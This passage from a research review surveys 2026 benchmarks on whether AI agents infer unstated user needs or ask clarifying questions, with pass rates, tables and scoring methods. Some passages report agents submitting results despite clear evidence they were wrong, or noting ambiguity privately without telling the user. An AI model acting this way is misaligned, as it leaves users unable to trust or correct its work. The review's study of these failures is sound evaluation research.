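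GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V3.1, passed 27.3%. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, did worst, passing 4.9%. These pass rates are a poor measure of how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios until a strong model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The gap between small and large models is too big for this selection process to explain.

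OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. GPT-4.1 passed 18.5% of scenarios, GPT-5 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The margins of error are about six or seven points, so the drop after GPT-5 isn't noise. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that this kind of inference may depend more on what developers emphasise in training than on raw capability. If so, a newer model that asks less than its predecessor could also be worse at inferring what users leave unstated.

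Reasoning didn't help much either. Extended thinking added 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, but left the other models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than its general-purpose V3.1. This is a more direct test of reasoning than the comparison of o3-mini with Llama, and it gives little evidence that thinking longer helps models infer what users want.

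Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 partial failures, focusing on those where the agent could have discovered what it needed. Often the agent acted on the phone's initial state without looking for anything else, such as a calendar conflict. Other agents turned on the main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. An agent that doesn't look is guessing without telling the user, even when a single action would give it the answer.

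### Inference and general capability

The newest models tested in *Implicit Intelligence* are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 198 conversations in which a simulated user mentions details that imply an unstated need. For each tested turn, another model wrote the marking criteria before any answer existed.

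In one conversation, a user asks what goes into a design package for a small street project and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. Qwen3.5-397B passed because it pointed out the risk, suggested marking the drawings as preliminary and warned that the schedule might need a buffer. GPT-5.5 received partial credit because it mentioned the coordination issue but mostly returned the checklist the user had asked for.

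Pass rates for needs implied by a single detail ranged from 20.4% for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to 72.9% for Qwen3.5-397B. When the model had to combine several details, they ranged from 6.5% to 75.4% for GPT-5.5. The two sets of scores had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with six standard tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and instruction-following. The standard tests correlate with one another about as strongly.

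This is the clearest evidence that inferring unstated needs improves with general capability. But the correlation covers models from one small enough for a laptop to the best commercial systems, so it is weak evidence about the difference between two consecutive flagship models. Noticing a further need is also not quite the same as choosing the right reading of an ambiguous request. The test dates from May 2026, four months before Astra's launch, so it can't confirm what OpenAI says about that model.

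Capability predicted less well whether a model would offer something useful after the user had signalled that the task was finished, with an average correlation of 0.51. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at only 37.2%. Kimi K2.6 nearly matched or beat GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests but passed just 7.4% of these turns. Harfi and colleagues then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria and had it answer again. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the new answers 80% of the time.

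Harfi and colleagues conclude that the low scores reflect default behaviour rather than a limit on what models can do. The experiment is less conclusive because Gemini had criteria describing what to look for. But a capable model could still miss unstated needs because of how its developer trained it to behave.

### What an agent learns from earlier sessions

An assistant that works with the same person for weeks can draw on more than one conversation. *π-BENCH* (2026) simulates five users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier), each with 20 tasks in a shared workspace where files persist. Every task starts with a brief request and has several *hidden intents*, requirements the user hasn't stated, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden intents.

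A simulated user, played by GPT-5.4, checks each reply and gives every hidden intent one of three marks. "Completed" means the agent's work satisfied the intent without the user stating it. "Inferred" means the agent asked a question aimed at that intent and the user then revealed it. "Provided" means the agent did neither, so the user had to bring it up. Human experts who audited a sample disagreed with 1.48% of these marks.

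The label "inferred" is misleading, because it means the agent learned the answer by asking. The benchmark's main measure, the proactivity score, counts "completed" and "inferred" intents equally, so the share of completed intents is the better measure of how well a model infers intent.

| Model | Completed | "Inferred" (by asking) | Provided by the user | Proactivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
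| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 67.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5% | 8.9% | 34.6% | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.6% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 53.3 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 50.2% | 11.3% | 38.5% | 58.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.4% | 10.8% | 43.8% | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% | 57.1 |

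The percentages pool all the hidden intents, while the proactivity score is an average over tasks, so the columns don't add up to it.

All nine models completed far more intents than they asked about, but the models that completed the most were not the ones that asked the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned the fewest intents by asking and also completed the fewest. It asked about only 15% of the intents it didn't complete, while Qwen3.6 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each asked about 28%. So in this test, the models that inferred best were also more likely to ask about the intents they didn't complete. This is consistent with the better-inference explanation, but it makes the absence of questions weak evidence that a model has understood the user. The differences in asking are only a few points across nine models, so they support only tentative conclusions.

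An agent could still complete an intent because its defaults happened to match what the user wanted. In one experiment, *π-BENCH* removed the earlier sessions to check whether agents used what they had learned about the user. This should lower the score only if agents had been inferring intent from the user's history. The proactivity score fell from 78.5 to 64.9 for GPT-5.4, from 61.9 to 52.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 64.8 to 59.7 for MiniMax M2.7, an average drop of 9.5 points.

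This is the best evidence that current agents use information about a specific user and don't just apply what suits most people. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the score also counts intents that an agent learned by asking, so part of the drop could come from fewer well-aimed questions. Even without the earlier sessions, the three models resolved more than half of the intents through questions, defaults or clues in the task.

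### Asking less and doing just as well

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) has the sharpest contrast between agents that ask and agents that don't. It gave shopping agents 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. Each task has about ten requirements. Roughly six are in the shopper's request, two are in a profile the agent can open, and two are revealed only if the agent asks the right question. The agent then has to recommend one product.

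| Model | Questions per task | Tasks solved | Met: in the request | Met: in the profile | Met: revealed only if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.4 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
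| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Du and colleagues identify two styles. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 ran 15 to 17 searches per task and asked the shopper something in only 10–20% of tasks, usually around the halfway point or later. GPT-5.4 ran about seven searches and asked in every task, nearly always at the start. Opus asked about one-thirteenth as many questions as GPT-5.4, yet it solved more tasks and met the requirements that only a question could reveal almost as often. Fewer questions therefore need not mean worse results. However, the long searches left more tasks unfinished. Opus finished only 84.6% of its tasks, compared with 99.4% for GPT-5.4.

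These results don't show that Opus inferred what the shopper wanted. Nearly all the models read the profile, so Opus usually knew the requirements listed there, and it met 72.8% of them. It rarely asked about the requirements that weren't in the profile, but it still met 68.6% of those. If knowing about a requirement raises the success rate by only about four points, most of the matches must have another cause.

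One likely cause is that many products have the hidden features anyway. In the example task, the shopper wants a wireless charger and would reveal two requirements if asked, an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB. Plenty of chargers meet both. GPT-5.4 asked five questions and learned only about the rating, but the charger it recommended had USB, so it got credit for that too.

Du and colleagues also built the tasks in a way that helps agents that don't ask. They started each task from one real product and took all the requirements from its features. An agent can therefore meet the hidden requirements by finding the one product that matches everything in the request. In 95.5% of the correct answers, the agent had found that exact product. Real shoppers usually don't have one particular product in mind, so an agent that never asked them questions would succeed less often.

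The requests are a better test of inference because some describe a feature without naming it. For example, the charger request describes micro-USB as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector". Average accuracy fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one such clue to 27.2% on tasks with three or more, while adding plainly stated requirements had no such effect. Working out these clues takes general knowledge about products. Evidence about the particular shopper helps only with the profile, where the agent just has to look it up and use it.

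The agents' instructions are another reason not to read the low number of questions as good inference. The agents were told that the shopper's answers contained part of the requirements, and to ask about anything still unknown. Yet Opus asked nothing in at least 80% of tasks. It may have preferred to spend its steps on searching, or been reluctant to ask. But it can't have concluded from the context that there was nothing left to learn, because it had been told that there was.

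## Do agents still ask when context cannot supply the answer?

In the shopping test, Claude Opus 4.6 could skip its questions and still do well, partly by luck. A stricter test leaves out details that an agent can't infer from context or guess by luck, such as an exact timeout in milliseconds that only the user knows. An agent that infers intent better still has just as much reason to ask about these details.

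Several research groups have built tests like this by removing information from tasks that agents can otherwise do. In the first half of 2026, leading models missed many of the gaps. By October, the best models did much better on the strictest of these tests.

### How HiL-Bench works

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve. Half are software tasks, in which the agent changes a real codebase, and half are database tasks, in which it turns a question into an SQL query. Trained annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a question that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous terms, such as "countries in the Middle East", which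 different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

Every gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the existing task and prevent a correct result. It needed a single definite answer, and resolving one gap could not reveal the answer to another. The answer could not appear anywhere the agent could look, and the agent could not find it by guessing or trying every possibility. A specific colour code qualifies, but port 8080 doesn't, because an experienced developer would try that first.

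Trinh and colleagues also checked the tasks by running models on them. Without the question tool, the models could pass a task at most 5% of the time. With all the answers supplied, at least one model had to come close to 90%. These checks show that agents can hardly ever complete the tasks without asking for the missing information, and that little else prevents them from succeeding.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of gaps. The tool returns the stored answer if the question targets one of the gaps, and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. According to the test's own web page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent receives instructions that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its environment. So if an agent doesn't ask,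 the reason can't be that it had no one to ask or that the operator discouraged questions.

Agents can discover most of the gaps only during the work. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool but no access to the databases or their documentation. The share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they are often visible in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of the gaps, and one that investigates more may find more to ask about.

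### What the early results showed

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of its questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The arithmetic mean would be 44%.

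In the table, an agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
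| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but its success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when it had to ask for missing information. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 67.3% to 1.3%, and it resolved only 27.0% of the information gaps.

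The falls in success look worse than the recall figures because an agent that asks about most of the gaps in a task still fails if it leaves one unresolved. If Opus had a 61.2% chance of resolving each of four gaps, and the gaps were independent, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it actually solved.

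The models failed in different ways. Database tasks had about 4.0 gaps on average and software tasks about 3.6, but the two GPT models asked only 1.0 to 1.8 questions per task. They may have held back questions, or they may not have noticed the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than the number of gaps, but only about a quarter of its questions addressed a gap.

The scoring probably makes all the models look somewhat worse than they are. The tool rejects questions that are too broad, and it fills only one gap when a question covers several. A human colleague would probably answer the whole question. But this can't explain most of what GPT-5.4 missed. Even if each of its 1.8 questions per software task had resolved a gap, it would have resolved only about half of the gaps.

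### What newer models do

Trinh and colleagues also report results for later models, with both task types combined. Recall was 18% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 25% for GPT-5.4 and 53% for GPT-5.5. Precision stayed at 53–56%, so GPT-5.5 must have asked roughly twice as many questions as GPT-5.4. These results are close to a comparison of one developer's successive models on the same tasks, which is otherwise missing. OpenAI's models asked about unrecoverable gaps more often over this period. Claude's recall hardly changed, from 49% for Opus 4.6 to 50% for Opus 4.7.

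In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. These scores are apparently the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. On that measure, GPT-5.5 had scored 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 27. Since agents can rarely solve these tasks without asking, the new leaders must be asking about a large share of the gaps. By the same rough arithmetic as before, Astra's score corresponds to a recall of about 74%.

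Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) claims that the models keep working toward the user's goal while "asking for clarification when needed". OpenAI makes a similar claim for Astra. These scores give both claims some independent support. They are also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the suppressed-asking explanation, in which agentic training stops the best models from asking.

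The scores may not reflect ordinary use, for two reasons. First, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, and developers can train models for this skill, as Trinh and colleagues did with a small open model. Second, the instructions tell the agent to ask, and most users don't think to include that instruction.

### The effect of instructions

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much such instructions matter. They took 500 GitHub issues, which are written reports of software problems, and had GPT-4o shorten them by cutting details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents received either the full issue or the short one. A simulated user with the full text could answer their questions.

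The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tried three instructions. The first told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, the second told it to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the third told it that asking was critical to success. Each cell of the table shows how often the agent asked about short issues, followed by how often it asked about full ones.

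| Model | "You can ask" | "Check first" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When the instructions told it to check for missing information, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from asking about 19% of the short issues to 91%, and it still asked far less often about the full ones. It could often tell that something was missing, but it didn't act on this without the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B also asked much more often, but it asked about full issues just as often as short ones, so its questions didn't depend on whether anything was missing.

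Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama reached 54%. Qwen 3 Coder, which had never asked when asking was optional, asked about six questions per issue.

The models could fill some of the gaps in this test without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some missing details by exploring the code, and Qwen 3 Coder made correct assumptions from what it already knew. The test also counted only questions in the first three turns, so if an agent read the code first and asked later, the test recorded it as not asking. For both reasons, the test overstates how often these models were wrong not to ask. The models are also old by now, but the effect of instructions suggests that an agent that asks well on HiL-Bench may not ask as well when nobody tells it to.

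Telling an agent that questions burden the user also makes it ask fewer of them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 100 tasks with missing details. It asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. That is roughly what the rule for when to ask predicts if each question burdens the user more. But the executive's answers also improved the agent's average progress through the tasks by less (16.7 points compared with 25.6), so some of the questions it dropped must have been useful.

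### Agents ask least where they have a default

In the main LHAW experiment, Pu and colleagues deleted one or two details from tasks in three agent benchmarks, then ran agents on each version to see whether the deletion mattered. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents always failed 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably inferred the missing details in 70. The ask rates below cover all three groups, so the ideal rate is below 100%. The first benchmark has tasks that use outside tools and data sources, and the second is TheAgentCompany, the simulated company that Gulati and colleagues also used.

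| Model | Tool tasks | Office tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the tool tasks, being able to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, still below the 100% it achieved on the original tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without the question tool, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2. This fits the better-inference explanation, since Sonnet did better without the missing details. But when both could ask, GPT-5.2 rose to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%. Better inference may have made some questions unnecessary, but Sonnet probably also failed to ask useful ones.

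Agents were also worse at asking about software in HiL-Bench, where none of the four models in the main comparison resolved more than 37% of the gaps in those tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know a lot about common engineering practice and fall back on it, even when it is wrong for the task. Database questions depend more on a particular business's definitions, so agents are more likely to recognise that they don't know the answer.

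Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in data science in *Ambig-DS*. In 51 tasks, they asked the agent to build a model that predicts one column of a table, but hid which column they meant. One task was originally to predict the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called "count". They renamed that column "val_1", added an artificial column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". They tried six ways of identifying the right column, including asking leading models, and none was reliably better than chance.

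When the agents couldn't ask, they chose the wrong column in 39–63% of runs. Letting them ask one question before they started raised the share of runs with the right column from 27% to 71% for GPT-5.4 and from 55% to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When told to be conservative about asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and 0% of the original ones. So a model from early 2026 could recognise when context couldn't supply missing information and ask for it, without questioning users who had already been clear.

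In another 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the description of the *metric*, the formula that scores the agent's predictions. Under the same conservative instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on only 5% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano asked none. A permissive instruction led to useful questions more often, but also to many needless ones about clear tasks.

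GPT-5.4's failure to ask about metrics is partly defensible, because it still built a model suited to the right metric in 72% of runs, and its average score fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. But GPT-5.4 Nano didn't ask either, and it was right in only 38% of runs. Agents seem to ask less when they have a default, whether or not that default is any good.

Search agents have a similar problem. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points at which an agent can search, ask or answer. The best of eleven models answered 43.1% correctly when given no hint that a question might be ambiguous. Searching repeatedly instead of asking often produced worse results than guessing.

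### Getting more questions out of the same model

If an agent can recognise gaps but doesn't look for them while it works, giving that job to a separate agent should help. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on software tasks with missing information. Their *scaffold*, the software around a model that organises its work, uses several agents and separates the search for missing information from the coding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this multi-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model. The multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

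Both setups used the same model, so in the standard setup the model wasn't using all of its ability to find and fill gaps. This counts against the idea that the single agent was silent because it had inferred everything it needed. Some of the improvement might come from the extra work that several agents do rather than from better questions. The result also doesn't show that training made the single agent reluctant to ask, because an agent busy writing code may not stop to look for gaps.

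The method of Edwards and Schuster still often missed necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). *CONTRA* compared the method with its own approach, so the comparison isn't neutral. That approach generates a wide range of possible questions and then filters out the ones that don't matter. Both approaches could ask up to five questions, and *CONTRA* reports that its own had the better balance of precision and recall with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

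### The limits of deleting the answer

These tests can't show how often agents meet unrecoverable gaps in real work. HiL-Bench excludes every gap that an agent could fill by inference, so it doesn't measure how well agents infer. Suppose two agents each meet 95 recoverable gaps and 5 unrecoverable ones. The first fills all 95 correctly but guesses wrongly at the other 5. The second asks about all 5 but gets 15 of the recoverable ones wrong. The second agent would score far higher on HiL-Bench, although it makes three times as many mistakes. If half of the 100 gaps were unrecoverable and the error rates stayed the same, the first agent would make 50 mistakes and the second about eight.

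These tests can't establish the true proportion. Stoisser and colleagues warn that their figures show how agents fail, not how common the failures are. In LHAW, agents always failed 146 of the 233 candidate versions of the office tasks, but the method favoured details that looked important and hard to guess. A test that pairs both kinds of gap would at least show how well one agent handles each.

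The other difficulty is that an agent can stay silent because it did not notice that information was missing, not because it inferred the answer or held back a question. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and concluded that the GPT models rarely detected missing information. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

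Sometimes an agent notices a problem and carries on anyway. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of the database runs where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong. But those runs didn't include the question tool, so it couldn't have asked. With the tool, the share was 40% (only eight of 20 runs), and GPT-5.3-Codex did the same in 12 of 34. In the column-prediction tasks of Stoisser and colleagues, some agents acknowledged the ambiguity in their reasoning, but at most 4% of final answers mentioned it in a way that would let the user correct the choice. These cases are closer to agents holding back a question, but there are too few to show how often that is why agents don't ask.

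How a test removes information also affects whether agents notice the gap. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to recognise. Their 285 versions all use deletion. Real users often write phrases like "the file", so agents may miss more gaps in ordinary requests than in these tests.

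## When an agent assumes instead of asking, how often is it right?

When an agent can look up the missing detail, stronger models generally do better, as the phone and workspace tests showed. Two studies from 2026 measured how well agents assume when the request doesn't settle what the user meant. In one, agents that mostly answered right away matched the user's meaning in about a third of conversations or fewer. In the other, agents wrote reports that had sound citations but did much less well at fitting the user's full question. Both results depend on the test's definition of what the user meant.

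### A simulated user who corrects wrong assumptions

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes what each simulated user wants with a *preference set*, the smallest list of specifications that leaves only one reading of the request. If a manager asks how senior employees are performing, "senior" could refer to age, rank or joining date, so the preference set would specify which one applies, where the cut-off lies and how to measure performance.

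At each turn the agent can answer or ask a question. The simulated user states a preference if the agent's answer violates it or the agent asks about it. If the agent asks about anything outside the set of preferences, the user tells it to use its best judgement. The conversation ends when an answer fits the whole set, or after ten turns.

Restricting the simulated user to the preference set stops it from giving the agent hints. Without this restriction, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when the small model Phi-4 did. With the restriction, its accuracy was about 62% in both cases.

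The study counts three kinds of mistake. It records an *incorrect assumption* each time the user has to correct the agent on a preference it didn't ask about, including repeated corrections on the same preference. A *repeated clarification* is a question about something the agent has already raised or the user has already settled. An *irrelevant clarification* is a question about something outside the preference set, and it counts for less early on, when the agent has the least information. For a request with two readings and one open preference, an early irrelevant question counts as half a mistake. The *clean interaction rate* is the share of conversations with none of these mistakes.

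The requests come from three existing datasets. AmbigQA has general-knowledge questions that people typed into Google, Ambrosia has questions to turn into database queries, and nvBench 2.0 has requests for charts. The default prompts did not mention that the requests were ambiguous.

| Model | Final accuracy, AmbigQA | Incorrect assumptions per conversation, AmbigQA | Clean, AmbigQA | Clean, Ambrosia | Clean, nvBench 2.0 |
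|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 0.81 | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% | 0.88 | 30.5% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 30.8% | 1.07 | 23.4% | 36.3% | 15.8% |
| Phi-4 | 34.3% | 1.13 | 21.5% | 34.8% | 16.3% |

All four models usually tried to answer in the first turn. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 needed 0.81 corrections per conversation, and the average preference set had only 1.26 items. The AmbigQA prompt told the models to state any assumptions they made, so they may have stated many of these wrong assumptions.

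### Why the clean rate cannot go much above a third

A clean rate of 32% is close to the best an agent can do if it always answers at once, so it doesn't necessarily indicate poor inference. Dutta and colleagues made a separate test case for each reading of a question, which turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 cases. One question asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. In one test case the user wants the date of the London premiere (4 November 2001), and in another the date it reached cinemas (16 November). Both users type the same words, so an agent that replies with one date can satisfy only one of them.

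Over the whole dataset, one answer per question can match at most 1,142 of the 3,649 targets, or 31.3%. Varying the answer between runs doesn't help, because the agent's probabilities of choosing each reading of a question still add up to at most 1. The agent can beat the limit only by asking a useful clarifying question or giving an answer that fits several readings. The same calculation gives limits of 42.4% for Ambrosia and 33.2% for nvBench 2.0.

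GPT-5.4's 31.84% on AmbigQA is just above the limit, so at least a few of its clean conversations must have involved a question or an answer that fitted several readings. Otherwise, the result is roughly what we'd expect if the model picked one valid reading each time. The variation in its clean rate between readings of the same question also fits this, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.47 if the model matched exactly one reading in three.

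Dutta and colleagues note that models with shorter conversations generally had higher clean rates, and suggest that these models were better at inferring the intended reading in the first turn. The test can't show this, because users who want different readings give the agent identical evidence. The pattern also isn't very regular. On Ambrosia, DeepSeek had the shortest conversations but only the second-highest clean rate. The four models' clean rates there were within three points of each other, although their final accuracy ranged from 45% to 66%.

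The gap between large and small models on AmbigQA more likely comes from differences in knowledge, since a model that doesn't know the facts can fail to match the user even when it understands the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) scored models against one randomly chosen reading of each question, before and after telling them which reading was meant. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 68.7%, but the small model Qwen3-8B only went from 33.1% to 33.7%, because it often didn't know the answer under any reading. These scores are higher than the clean rates partly because about four in ten of the questions had only one reading.

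On nvBench 2.0, all the models scored far below the 33.2% limit, so unlucky choices between valid readings can't fully explain their scores. Dutta and colleagues found that models guessed which column belonged on which axis. Some also mistook a few example rows for the complete table and rejected valid requests because a value wasn't in those rows.

The test could also understate how often assumptions are right for real users, because it gives every reading equal weight. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to find all the "equally plausible" answers to each question. But people who ask when a film came out presumably mean the cinema release far more often than the premiere. If nine in ten mean the cinema release, an agent that always gives that date would be right for 90% of users but only 50% of the test cases.

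Sometimes the list of readings leaves out the obvious one. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", the annotators listed the three most recent seasons before January 2018. An agent answering in 2026 with the date of the current season would match none of them.

So the figure of about 31% measures how much guessing hurts performance when nothing in the request favours one user's reading over another's. It doesn't estimate how often agents' assumptions are right in ordinary use.

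### What happened when GPT-5.4 was told to ask

In a second prompt, Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that the requests would be ambiguous and that it should always clarify before answering. In a third, called DisPO, they told it to ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one turn, accept the user's answers as final and not default to the best-known reading. The table shows the results on AmbigQA.

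| Prompt | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Final accuracy | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Always clarify | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 59.8% | 24.6% |
| Selective rules (DisPO) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 64.7% | 39.5% |

The instruction to always clarify cut incorrect assumptions by about two thirds, but conversations became more than twice as long and fewer of them were clean. GPT-5.4 often kept asking about a point the user had already settled. For example, after learning that a "why" question was about capability and not motivation, it asked about narrower kinds of capability. The same instruction worked better for charts, where a table leaves less to ask about than an open question does. The clean rate rose from 19.9% to 29.6%, and conversations grew only from 1.83 to 2.30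 turns.

The selective rules raised the clean rate to 39.5% on AmbigQA and 44.8% on Ambrosia. Both figures exceed the limits for an agent that answers immediately, so some of the improvement must have come from useful questions. The rules might do worse on other datasets, because Dutta and colleagues developed them from 600 conversations on the same three datasets.

This is further evidence that a model's default behaviour understates its ability to ask; Vijayvargiya and colleagues found the same with software tasks. GPT-5.4 had not inferred everything it needed, since it made far fewer wrong assumptions when told to ask. But both prompts described the requests as ambiguous, and the test included no clear ones, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could have picked out the unclear requests by itself.

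Answering first was also fairly sensible here, because the user corrected a wrong assumption in the next turn, which took about as long as answering a question would have.

### Research questions with the details taken out

A wrong assumption wastes more work when the answer takes many steps to produce. *Deep research agents* search the web and academic papers repeatedly, then write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of what these agents do when the question leaves something out.

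In a study of what people omit from their questions, three junior researchers questioned a research agent over two weeks, revising each question until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first one. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

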